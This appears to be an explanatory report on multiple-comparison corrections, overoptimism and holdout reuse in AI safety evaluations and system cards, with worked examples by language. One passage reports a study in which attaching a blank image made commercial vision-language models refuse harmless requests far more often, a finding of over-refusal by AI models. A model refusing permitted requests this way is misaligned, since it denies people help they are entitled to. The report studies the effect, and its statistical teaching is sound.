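# Multiple comparisons in AI safety evaluations: should the checks used in exploratory data mining govern subgroup reporting?

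## How repeated testing produces false findings, and where AI safety evaluations repeat tests

The problem of multiple comparisons arises when an analyst runs many tests on the same data. Chance alone makes some of the results look striking, and the more tests the analyst runs, the more extreme the largest chance result is likely to be. Exploratory data mining, which searches a dataset for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, has two routine defences against this: a stricter threshold for each test, and a final check on data that played no part in the search. AI companies are in a similar position when they check a model for safety, because they run dozens of evaluations, break some of the results down by language, user group or type of harm, and decide which numbers to publish.

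### The terms of a statistical test

Suppose an AI model fails on 10% of a large collection of safety prompts, meaning it gives harmful help where it should have declined. To find out whether the model does worse in Swahili, its developer runs 400 Swahili prompts and counts 52 failures, or 13%. The null hypothesis is the default claim that a researcher tries to reject with a test. Here, it is that the failure rate in Swahili is the same 10% as everywhere else.

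The engineering tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) defines the p-value as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. With a true rate of 10% and 400 Swahili prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. The observed gap of 3 points is two standard errors, and a gap at least that large in either direction occurs by chance a little under 5% of the time. This p-value is just below the conventional significance threshold (α) of 0.05, so the developer rejects the null hypothesis.

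If the true Swahili rate is 10%, that rejection is a false positive, and α is the rate of false positives that the developer agreed to tolerate. The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a stated size. If the true Swahili rate is 13%, the test has a power of about 50% with 400 prompts and about 20% with 100. A large p-value is therefore, as Krishnamachari puts it, only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis.

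All of this assumes that the developer chose Swahili before looking at the results. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst states a hypothesis and then tests it on data that played no part in suggesting it. In an exploratory analysis, the analyst searches the data for hypotheses worth testing. A developer who scans 40 languages, notices that Swahili has the worst score, and then computes a p-value from those same Swahili prompts is applying a confirmatory test to an exploratory finding. The 5% applies to a single comparison chosen in advance, not to the worst of 40. Many real discoveries begin with exploration, but it is misleading to present an exploratory finding as if it had been the hypothesis from the start.

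### The chance of at least one false positive

How much damage does the scanning do? Take k tests in which every null hypothesis is true, so that there is nothing to find. Each test has a probability α of a false positive and a probability 1 − α of correctly coming up empty. If the tests are independent, the probability that all k come up empty is (1 − α) multiplied by itself k times, and the probability of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

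1 − (1 − α)^k

Across 20 tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20), and the expected number of false positives is one (20 × 0.05).

If 20 tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, they produce one false positive on average, whether or not they are independent. The chance of getting at least one does depend on independence. It is about 64% if the tests are independent, but close to 5% if they are near-copies, such as 20 rewordings of one set of prompts, because near-copies pass or fail together. When near-copies do produce a false positive, nearly all 20 produce it at once. Evaluations of a single AI model overlap in what they measure, so the real chance of at least one false positive usually lies between 5% and 64%.

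### Why the best of many scores is too high

Ranking noisy scores and keeping the top one causes the same problem, even without p-values. Suppose a developer has 20 variants of a model and doesn't know that each one gives a safe answer 80% of the time. The developer tests each variant on its own random draw of 400 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so the scores scatter around 80% even though the variants are equally safe.

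The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, or 3.7 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. The winning variant will therefore score 83.7% on average, but if the developer tests it again on 400 fresh items, the average result is 80%. The difference is overoptimism, the amount by which a selected winner's score overstates its performance on new data. Nobody has cheated, and each score on its own is an unbiased estimate. The bias arises entirely because the developer reports the same score it used to pick the variant.

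| Number of tests or variants | Chance of at least one false positive at 5% | Expected number of false positives | Average overoptimism of the best score (standard error 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 92% | 2.5 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 5.0 points |

The overoptimism grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of items. Using 1,600 items per variant would halve every figure in the last column. The overoptimism is greatest when all 20 variants are equally good. When they differ in quality, the top score reflects merit as well as luck and overstates true performance by less. The effect is also smaller if all 20 are tested on the same 400 items, because the luck of the draw is then common to them and cannot favour one over another.

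The same example applies to subgroups. If the 20 scores are for one model tested in 20 languages, and the model is equally safe in all of them, the highest score will be about 83.7% and the lowest about 76.3%. A reader would see a gap of more than 7 points between languages where no real gap exists.

### What AI developers test and report

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Many are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, which developers reuse to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass/fail rates. The standard errors above apply to these rates. Yu and colleagues also found that the benchmarks typically come with point estimates but no confidence intervals, so a reader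 cannot tell a 3-point difference that matters from one that chance would produce on a 400-item test.

Developers publish the results in a system card, which reports the evaluations of a released model. System cards have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company released in September, lists 36 named capability evaluations in its table of contents. Its chapters on safeguards and on agentic safety (the behaviour of a model that takes actions by itself) add 16 safety evaluations, on topics including child safety, self-harm, political bias and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The total of 52 excludes the chapters on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, alignment and model welfare.

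If Anthropic compared the new model with its predecessor on all 52 evaluations at the 5% threshold, and nothing had changed, it would expect 2.6 false positives on average. If the evaluations were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 93%.

Reporting results by subgroup multiplies the number of comparisons. A subgroup result covers one slice of an evaluation, such as a language, a demographic group or a category of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate scores in six categories for users under 18, from eating disorders to gore, and further scores by type of harm for requests that combine text and images. If each of Anthropic's 16 safety evaluations had six slices like these, there would be 96 comparisons with the previous model. Even if nothing had really changed, between four and five of them on average would show a false alarm or a false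 improvement.

Developers sometimes consider chance when reporting results for such slices. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on its predecessor on the image tests and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant." It attaches this caveat to the one result that got worse, but the improvements could also be noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes better behaviour in conversations about biological weapons, worse behaviour on surveillance and influence operations, and an election-integrity score slightly below the previous model's but within the margin of error.

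### Many tests, adaptive tests and selective reporting

Critics of AI evaluations often conflate three practices that distort results in different ways: running many tests, choosing the next test based on the last result, and publishing only some of the results.

The formula above covers the simplest case, in which a developer fixes a list of 52 evaluations, runs them all and reports every result. Some of the notable results will be flukes, but the reader can see how many tests there were and discount accordingly. It also helps if the developer states in advance which results the decision will depend on. Krishnamachari advises researchers to name one primary metric before the experiment and to report a small set of secondary ones whether or not they make the method look good. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes a roughly similar division, with evaluations that inform the company's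 risk thresholds under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another. This is like naming a primary metric only if OpenAI sorted the evaluations before it saw the scores.

In adaptive testing, earlier results influence which test to run next, which items to include, or which version of the model to try. The number of tests run is then no longer a reliable guide to the risk of a false finding. Even an analyst who runs a single test can have this problem, if different data would have led to a different test. Krishnamachari cites the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who named this the garden of forking paths, and concludes that the effective number of tests can be much larger than the number a paper reports.

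AI developers routinely adapt their tests, usually for good reasons. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark for Astra around cases that its existing models were handling badly, because earlier tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. For its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), it used attacks that automated attackers had devised against past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores on these attacks are therefore expected.

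This effect can be large. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. On a test built only from prompts the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 90%, even though they are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual distortion is smaller, but it still favors the newer model.

Developers can also change a model in response to a test. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the separate filtering software switched off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused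 throughout.

Outside testing is meant to prompt repairs like this one, and the product is presumably safer as a result. But the second score is weaker evidence than the first, because it came from the test that had prompted the repair, while the first came from a test that had not influenced the variant being examined. The perfect second score could reflect either a general improvement in the model's caution or a narrow fix to the behaviour that SecureBio had flagged.

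Selective reporting means publishing some results, chosen by how they came out, without disclosing the rest. It can happen without adaptive testing. A developer could fix 20 tests in advance, run each once, and publish only the one that came out well. One success in 20 is about what chance produces at the 5% threshold, while one success in a single test is decent evidence, but readers can't tell these apart unless they know how many tests were run. SecureBio's account describes adaptive testing without selective reporting, since it gives both the bad result and the good one. System cards alone cannot show how often AI developers leave results out, because an omission leaves no trace in the document.

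### The argument under examination

From these pieces one can build a case that AI developers should handle subgroup results as careful data miners handle their discoveries. In premises, it runs:

1. Searching through many tests raises the chance of false findings and inflates the best scores.
2. AI developers search. They run many evaluations, split the results into subgroups, and revise tests and models as results come in.
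3. What they publish is a selection from that search.
4. In exploratory data mining, corrections for multiple comparisons (the Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg methods are the common ones) and validation on holdout data, which the analyst keeps out of all fitting and selection, repair this fault.
5. Therefore corrections and holdouts should govern the reporting of subgroup results in AI safety evaluations.

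Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what companies do. System cards document much of the searching, but evidence of the selecting has to come from outside sources. Premise 4 depends on how well the repairs work in the field they come from, and under what conditions. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that a subgroup result in a system card is similar enough to a data miner's discovery for the same remedy to suit both. Data miners correct for multiple comparisons mainly to avoid announcing a pattern that isn't there, but in a safety evaluation the pattern may be a harm, so evaluators also need to avoid missing a real one.

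## Corrections for multiple comparisons and the choice of what to count

A correction for multiple comparisons makes each test harder to pass in order to limit an error rate across a whole set of tests, called the family. Applying one requires deciding which error rate to control and which tests belong to the family, and either decision can change whether a given p-value passes.

### Two error rates

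Suppose a family contains m tests. Let R be the number of null hypotheses the analyst rejects, and V the number of those rejections that are false positives. The analyst knows R but not V. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the rejections. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, give the usual convention for the awkward case in which the analyst rejects nothing:

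FDR = E[V / R], where V / R counts as 0 if R = 0

Suppose an analyst announces 100 discoveries, five of them false. A 5% false discovery rate permits this on average. Under the family-wise standard the list is a failure, as it would be with only one false discovery. If every null hypothesis in the family is true, every rejection is false, so V / R, the share of rejections that are false, equals 1 whenever there are any rejections, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate is never larger than the family-wise error rate, so controlling it is more lenient.

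### Three rules applied to ten languages

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests and α = 0.05, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. According to *Etymologia* (2015), the method is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni but was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn.

Holm's procedure starts at the same threshold and relaxes it with each comparison. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and declares that result and all those after it non-significant.

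The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. As the lecture slides *Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021) describe it, the k-th smallest p-value has the threshold α × k/m. The analyst starts with the largest p-value and moves down until one is at or below its threshold, then rejects that null hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value.

Suppose a developer compares a model's failure rate in each of ten languages with a reference rate of 10%. The p-values below are invented, except the one for Swahili, which comes from the earlier example (52 failures in 400 prompts).

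| Rank | Language | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni (0.005) | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amharic | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | reject | reject | reject |
| 2 | Zulu | 0.0041 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | reject | reject | reject |
| 3 | Bengali | 0.0058 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | – | reject | reject |
| 4 | Yoruba | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | – | – | reject |
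| 5 | Urdu | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | – | – | reject |
| 6 | Thai | 0.029 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | – | – | reject |
| 7 | Swahili | 0.046 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | – | – | – |
| 8 | Hindi | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | – | – | – |
| 9 | French | 0.44 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| 10 | Spanish | 0.73 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | – | – | – |

Without any correction, seven languages differ significantly from the reference. Two remain significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and six under Benjamini-Hochberg. Urdu's p-value of 0.027 is above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.025, but Urdu still counts as significant because Thai, which has a larger p-value, meets its own threshold.

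The lists differ because the methods have different guarantees. A developer who always uses Bonferroni or Holm will publish a table with one or more false entries at most 5% of the time. If the developer always uses Benjamini-Hochberg instead, the false share of each list will average at most 5% over many tables. This doesn't make each of the six languages 95% certain, because the guarantee applies to the procedure and not to individual entries. The evidence is weaker for Yoruba, Urdu and Thai, which barely made the list, than for Amharic.

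Holm's method rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, while controlling the family-wise error rate at the same level. For a list of p-values, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that a reader can apply it to one result without seeing the others.

### Dependence between tests

The Bonferroni guarantee holds however the tests are related. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so ten tests at a threshold of 0.005 have at most a 0.05 chance of producing any false positives.

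Holm's procedure also has this property. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects a true one, all m₀ are still unrejected, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of their p-values is at or below α/m₀ is at most m₀ × α/m₀, which is α.

Benjamini-Hochberg requires stronger assumptions than Bonferroni. Its original guarantee assumes independent tests, and later work extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high result on one test makes high results on the others more likely. To cover every possible kind of dependence, the analyst must divide all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests this sum is 2.93, and only the Amharic result remains significant, whereas more than one does under Bonferroni.

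Rognon-Vael and Rossell study another way to get the same protection. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a true null produces an e-value of 20 or more at most 5% of the time. Procedures built on e-values control the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. In their simulations, this protection again reduced power, which was only moderate unless the samples or the effects were large.

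Benchmark results for a single AI model are strongly dependent on one another. Developers often translate one set of prompts into many languages, so if the prompts happen to be unusually hard, the failure count rises in every language. Developers also compare many results with one reference. If models A and B are both compared with model C, and the three scores have independent errors of equal size, the errors in the differences A − C and B − C have a correlation of 0.5, because both include C's error. Many evaluations also use another AI model as the grader, and its quirks affect every score.

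If a model is consistently cautious, its true scores will all be high, but the errors in measuring those scores may still be independent. Only dependence between the errors changes how often chance produces a false finding.

Bonferroni overcorrects when the tests' errors rise and fall together. If 20 tests are near-copies, the chance of any false positive is close to 5% without a correction, and dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance towards 0.25%. The Romano-Wolf procedure avoids this by estimating the dependence from the data. It resamples the test items many times, records the largest chance difference in the family each time, and sets the threshold from the distribution of those maxima. If the tests are near-copies, the largest of 20 chance differences is hardly bigger than any one of them, so the threshold stays close to that of a single test.

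In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared eleven strategies for handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, while building evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations made all pairwise comparisons among three to 20 models or prompts, using the same test items for each. On continuous scores, with a target family-wise error rate of 5%, the actual rate under Bonferroni was 4.2% with three models or prompts and 2.3% with 20, so the correction became more conservative as the number of comparisons grew.

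However, the gains in power were small. Arawjo measured how often each method found the truly best group to be significantly different from every other group. Averaged over the simulations with continuous scores, the rate was 39.3% for Bonferroni, 40.5% for Holm and 41.5% for Romano-Wolf. Benjamini-Hochberg reached 45.5%, but it controls the more lenient error rate, and Arawjo includes it only for reference.

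Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for evaluations with at least 30 items and Shaffer's procedure for smaller ones. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's by using the logical links between comparisons (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C). If any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Romano-Wolf can produce too many false positives, and Arawjo advises using Shaffer's procedure throughout. Safety results split by language or type of harm will often meet this condition, because a well-behaved model fails rarely.

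### Which tests belong to the family

The choice of family, meaning the set of tests corrected together, can change a threshold by a factor of a hundred, while choosing between Bonferroni and a more sophisticated method changes power by a couple of points in these simulations. The Amharic result, with its p-value of 0.0008, can serve as an example. Suppose the language table belongs to a system card with 16 safety evaluations, the number in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and each covers the same ten languages. Suppose too that the developer ran everything on five checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training) and did the same for its last four models.

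| Family | Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Is Amharic significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic alone | 1 | 0.05 | yes |
| One table | 10 | 0.005 | yes |
| One system card | 160 | 0.0003 | no |
| One model, all checkpoints | 800 | 0.00006 | no |
| Four models, all checkpoints | 3,200 | 0.00002 | no |

The Amharic data are the same in every row. A p-value of 0.0008 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 62 tests.

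Benjamini-Hochberg also depends on the family, but the effect of adding tests depends on their p-values. If each of the card's other 15 evaluations gives the same ten p-values as this one, the threshold for 0.029 is still 0.03 (0.05 × 96/160), and the same six languages pass. If the other 150 p-values are all above 0.05, none of the six passes, not even Amharic.

A developer could exploit this to make Swahili count as significant by adding 30 comparisons that are certain to pass, such as one between the model with its safeguards and the model without them. Swahili would then rank 37th of 40, with a threshold of 0.04625, and its p-value of 0.046 would pass.

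In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, the medical epidemiologist Perneger (1998) challenged defenders of the method to say whether the count should include tests that the researcher ran but did not publish, tests in other papers on the same data, or every test the researcher has performed in a lifetime. He concluded that no statistical theory answers these questions.

One workable approach is to let the claim determine which tests belong in the family to correct for. If a developer planned in advance to test Amharic and claims only that the model does worse in Amharic, the family contains one test. If the claim is "these are the languages in which the model does worse", the family contains every test in the language table. If the claim is that nothing in the system card got significantly worse, it contains every test in the card. Tests of earlier checkpoints also count if the developer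 used their scores to choose which checkpoint to release and then reports those same scores, but not if it chose the checkpoint on other grounds.

The choice of correction also depends on what the developer will do with the results. If the developer will repair each language separately, at a cost that depends only on that language, the number of other languages should not affect the decision to repair Amharic. But if a single alarm in any language delays the release, the developer needs to know the chance of at least one false alarm.

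In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) group their 69 tests into nine families, one for each claim. They studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and found that attaching a blank image raised refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models. The primary family tests whether the blank image changes refusals in each of ten models, and uses Holm's correction. A family of ten tests on image properties such as colour and size uses Benjamini-Hochberg, because the question there was which properties matter at all.

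They also admit that "no multiplicity family in this paper was fixed in advance." They had recorded some individual predictions before running the experiments, but chose the families after seeing the measurements. Researchers who do this can, knowingly or not, group the tests to suit the results.

The admission barely affects the main finding. Correcting within families changes whether the result is significant in only two of the 69 tests, and 36 remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction across all 69, including the effect in the three commercial models. The family boundaries do matter for the weaker results. One open model, Gemma, refused 9 points more often with the blank image, with a p-value of 0.0117. Four results in the primary family of ten are stronger, so Holm's threshold for Gemma is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and its result is not significant. If the family had excluded two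 of the models that showed no effect, the threshold would have been 0.0125 and Gemma's result would have been significant.

Software can determine the family of comparisons without the user noticing. The main function of evalstats corrects for all the comparisons in the spreadsheet it receives, so deleting rows before the analysis also shrinks the family.

### The case against routine correction

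Some statisticians and epidemiologists prefer not to correct for multiple comparisons at all. Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, made the best-known case for this view in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his the clearest formulation of the objection.

Rothman argues that correcting for multiple comparisons can reduce false positives only by making the analyst miss more real effects. Routine correction makes sense if chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe, an assumption he calls the universal null hypothesis. Empirical science instead assumes that nature follows regular laws that observation can uncover. He concludes that leaving p-values unadjusted will lead to fewer mistakes when the data are observations of nature rather than random numbers. He adds that scientists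 who avoid uncertain leads may miss important findings.

How well this applies to AI depends on the comparison. Languages differ greatly in how much training text exists, so a model is unlikely to be exactly as safe in Amharic as in English, and "no difference anywhere" is a poor default assumption when comparing languages. But two checkpoints saved a day apart may well behave identically on most evaluations, so chance is a good first explanation for scattered small differences between them.

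Perneger adds that a correction makes the meaning of one result depend on how many others the researcher looked at. In his example, a patient's red blood cell measurement is abnormally low if it is the only test, but normal if the doctor also ordered a platelet count. He writes, "Evidence in data is what the data say", and argues that the number of other tests is irrelevant to that evidence.

Perneger also claims that Bonferroni doesn't tell researchers what they want to know, because it can show that two groups differ somewhere among 20 variables, but not where. Andrew Frane points out in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods* that this is a mistake. Perneger's description fits a single overall test of all 20 variables. Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so the analyst can name the variables that passed. In the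 language table, the developer can name Amharic and Zulu.

Perneger's more lasting argument is that a Bonferroni adjustment helps with repeated decisions but doesn't help a scientist who wants to know what one set of data shows. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their theory of tests in the 1920s to guide repeated decisions. Perneger's example is a factory that inspects a sample of light bulbs from each lot and rejects the lot if too many are defective. If the inspector draws 20 samples from a lot and rejects it when any one of them looks bad, good lots will fail far too often, and a Bonferroni adjustment corrects this. A company that repeatedly uses similar tests to decide on releases looks much more like the factory than the scientist.

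He also lists cases in which adjustment makes sense, including searching for associations without prior hypotheses and repeating the same test in many subsamples, such as age or income groups, without a prior reason to expect them to differ. A safety evaluation broken down by language or user group often closely fits the second case. So even a sharp critic of Bonferroni accepts it for this kind of table, although he thinks an honest description of "what was done and why" should be enough even then.

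Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, follows much the same policy. Mao gave three small open models a repetitive task in which a software tool occasionally failed, then measured how they explained the failures and their stated confidence. Mao reports 18 significance tests at the 0.05 level without correction, arguing that a mechanical correction would not make the paper more honest because most results already come with effect sizes and standard errors, and tells readers to treat every p-value as exploratory. Mao also discloses repeating two of the tests with more data because the first p-values were borderline (0.061 and 0.122). With the extra data, the p-values rose to 0.375 and 0.584.

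Because Mao states the number of tests, readers can do the correction themselves. If there were no real effects, 18 tests at the 0.05 level would produce 0.9 false positives on average. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0028. The finding that models' stated confidence varies less when they explain failures in batches has a p-value below 0.0001, so it passes. The finding that models state lower confidence when told directly about a failure has a p-value of 0.006. It fails Bonferroni and Holm but passes Benjamini-Hochberg, so it is reasonable to investigate further, but the evidence for it is weak.

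### A developer who ran 200 slices and asserts one

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends the opposite view to Perneger's in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*. She calls those who share her view error statisticians. They hold that data support a claim only if the method used would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. How a researcher searched for a result affects the method's ability to expose errors, so it also affects what the result shows. Her opponents accept the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so the researcher's other plans and searches do not affect it.

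Mayo applies this to audits of AI systems. She discusses "fairness hacking", described by Meding and Hagendorff in 2024, in which an auditor tries different protected attributes or definitions of fairness until a difference appears or a real one disappears. She observes that critics of the practice are reasoning like error statisticians, because they object to how easily the method would have produced the same finding by mistake.

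Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor in 200 slices and announces that the new model is safer for one group of users, with a p-value of 0.001. On Perneger's principle about evidence, the data for that group are equally strong evidence whether or not the developer examined the other 199 slices. On Mayo's view, the claim has passed a much weaker test than it seems. If nothing had changed and the slices were independent, a slice chosen in advance would give a result this strong 0.1% of the time, while a search through all 200 would find at least one about 18% of the time.

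Rothman's argument has some merit here. Suppose 20 of the 200 differences are real improvements, and each has a 50% chance of reaching a p-value of 0.001 or less. On average, the developer will find ten of them along with about 0.2 false positives, so about 98% of such findings will be true. That share drops to about 70% if only one of the differences is real, and to zero if none is. A reader cannot tell from the number of slices alone which of these situations the developer is in.

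The other 199 results are relevant because they help show whether chance could explain the announced slice's p-value of 0.001. If no other slice reached 0.001, chance is a serious alternative explanation. If ten slices did, chance is a very poor explanation for most of them, since it would produce only 0.2 such results on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also treats these cases differently. When only one of the 200 p-values is as low as 0.001, its threshold is 0.00025 and it fails. When ten are that low, the threshold for the tenth is 0.0025 and all ten pass.

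The developer in the example has not shown the reader these results. Perneger would object to that too, since he proposes describing all the tests and the reasons for them instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. The two camps disagree about whether to adjust the p-value of 0.001, but neither position justifies leaving out the other 199 results.

Mayo thinks that some searches do not weaken a finding. When police compare DNA from a crime scene with a whole database and find one match, the size of the search does not weaken the match. The crime certainly happened, the matching procedure is reliable, and ruling out the other people in the database strengthens the case. Some safety findings are like this. If a tester tries 200 jailbreaks and one gets the model to write working instructions for a weapon, the transcript proves that the model can do it, regardless of the 199 failed attempts.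 A failure rate that looks high in one language out of 200 is different because we don't yet know whether anything is wrong at all.

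## Holdout data and repeated use of the same test

Corrections for multiple comparisons raise the threshold for accepting a result. Data miners can also guard against false findings without raising that threshold, by searching one set of cases and checking the best result on a holdout set that played no part in the search. This check becomes less reliable if the holdout data influences the search, which can easily happen without anyone noticing.

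### Why cross-validation flatters the winner

Cross-validation lets an analyst use every case for both fitting and testing. The analyst divides the data into parts, fits a model to all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single case. For one method chosen in advance, the average score is a nearly unbiased estimate of performance on new data.

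When an analyst cross-validates many methods and keeps the best, that method's score is overoptimistic, like that of the best of the 20 model variants described earlier. Each model is tested only on cases it was not fitted to, but the analyst uses every case to choose between the models.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each one, step by step, to reduce its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout. The true error fell at first but began to rise after 30 to 40 steps, because further tuning only fitted the quirks of each dataset's 64 cases.

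Selecting a method by its leave-one-out score can also lead to the wrong choice. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of a classifier, which has one setting for all input variables, with a flexible version, which has a separate setting for each. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so a perfectly tuned flexible version can never do worse. In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, even though the flexible version usually had the better leave-one-out score. On a heart disease dataset, an analyst who trusted that score would have chosen the flexible version, which misclassified 22.8% of test cases, over the simple version, which misclassified 16.7%.

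Nested cross-validation corrects the estimate by treating the search as part of the fitting. The analyst leaves out one part of the data, runs the entire search on the rest (using cross-validation within it), and tests the winning model on the part left out. The analyst repeats this for each part in turn and averages the results. With ten parts, the ten searches may pick ten different models, so the average measures how well the search procedure works rather than how good any particular model is.

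A sealed holdout tests the actual model. The analyst sets some cases aside at the start, searches freely in the rest, and scores the final choice once on the cases set aside. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for both the search and the test. If a dataset of 2,000 people includes only 200 with a rare condition, setting aside a fifth of them leaves 40 for checking a result about that condition.

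### A limit on the error of the best score

Suppose an analyst has k models, all fixed in advance, and scores each on the same n fresh cases. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of one model's score missing its true accuracy by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the true accuracy is. Adding up these chances, as in the argument for Bonferroni, gives at most 2k·e^(−2nε²) for the chance that any of the k scores is off by that much. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

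ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every score is within ε of its true value, including the score of whichever model wins. The table uses δ = 5% and two sample sizes, the 2,000 people in the example above and the 200 with the rare condition.

| Number of models (k) | Margin with 2,000 people | Margin with the 200 who have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 9.6 points |
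| 100 | 4.6 points | 14.4 points |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 18.0 points |
| 1 million | 6.6 points | 20.9 points |
| 1 billion | 7.8 points | 24.7 points |

The last column applies to sensitivity, the share of people with the condition that a model correctly identifies, because only they count towards it. Testing a billion models instead of one widens the margin by a factor of only 2.6, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. Cutting the cases from 2,000 to 200 widens it by a factor of 3.2, so a small subgroup can weaken the guarantee more than a very large search does.

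These margins hold when the analyst scores the models on new people, but they do not apply to leave-one-out scores, which use the same cases to refit and test the models.

The bound also covers the worst case, in which true accuracy is 50%, where chance errors are largest, and the models' chance errors do not occur together. For the 20 variants tested on 400 items, it gives a margin of 9.1 points, while the average overoptimism was 3.7. Real candidates are often near-copies that get the same cases right and wrong, which reduces the inflation further. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites 2019 work by Horia Mania and colleagues that proves tighter bounds for models whose predictions mostly agree. A search through billions of variations on a few methods is likely to include many near-copies.

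### When the holdout shapes the next model

The bound also requires the analyst to fix the k models before seeing any holdout scores. Changing a model after seeing its score and trying again breaks this condition, even if the analyst counts every attempt.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how reusing a holdout can inflate measured accuracy. They created 20,000 cases with 10,000 variables of pure noise and labelled each case at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the cases for training and the other half as the holdout. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training data, checked each against the holdout, and kept those with a sizeable correlation of the same sign in both. A classifier that combined 500 of these variables scored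 over 63% on the holdout.

A short calculation reproduces that figure. About 5% of the noise variables, or about 500 of the 10,000, pass both checks by luck. In the holdout, each of these is shifted towards the correct label by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. That is negligible for one variable, but the 500 shifts are all in the same direction and add up to 7.6, against a random spread of √500, or 22.4. The total is therefore centred about a third of a standard deviation on the correct side, where a normal variable has the correct sign 63% of the time.

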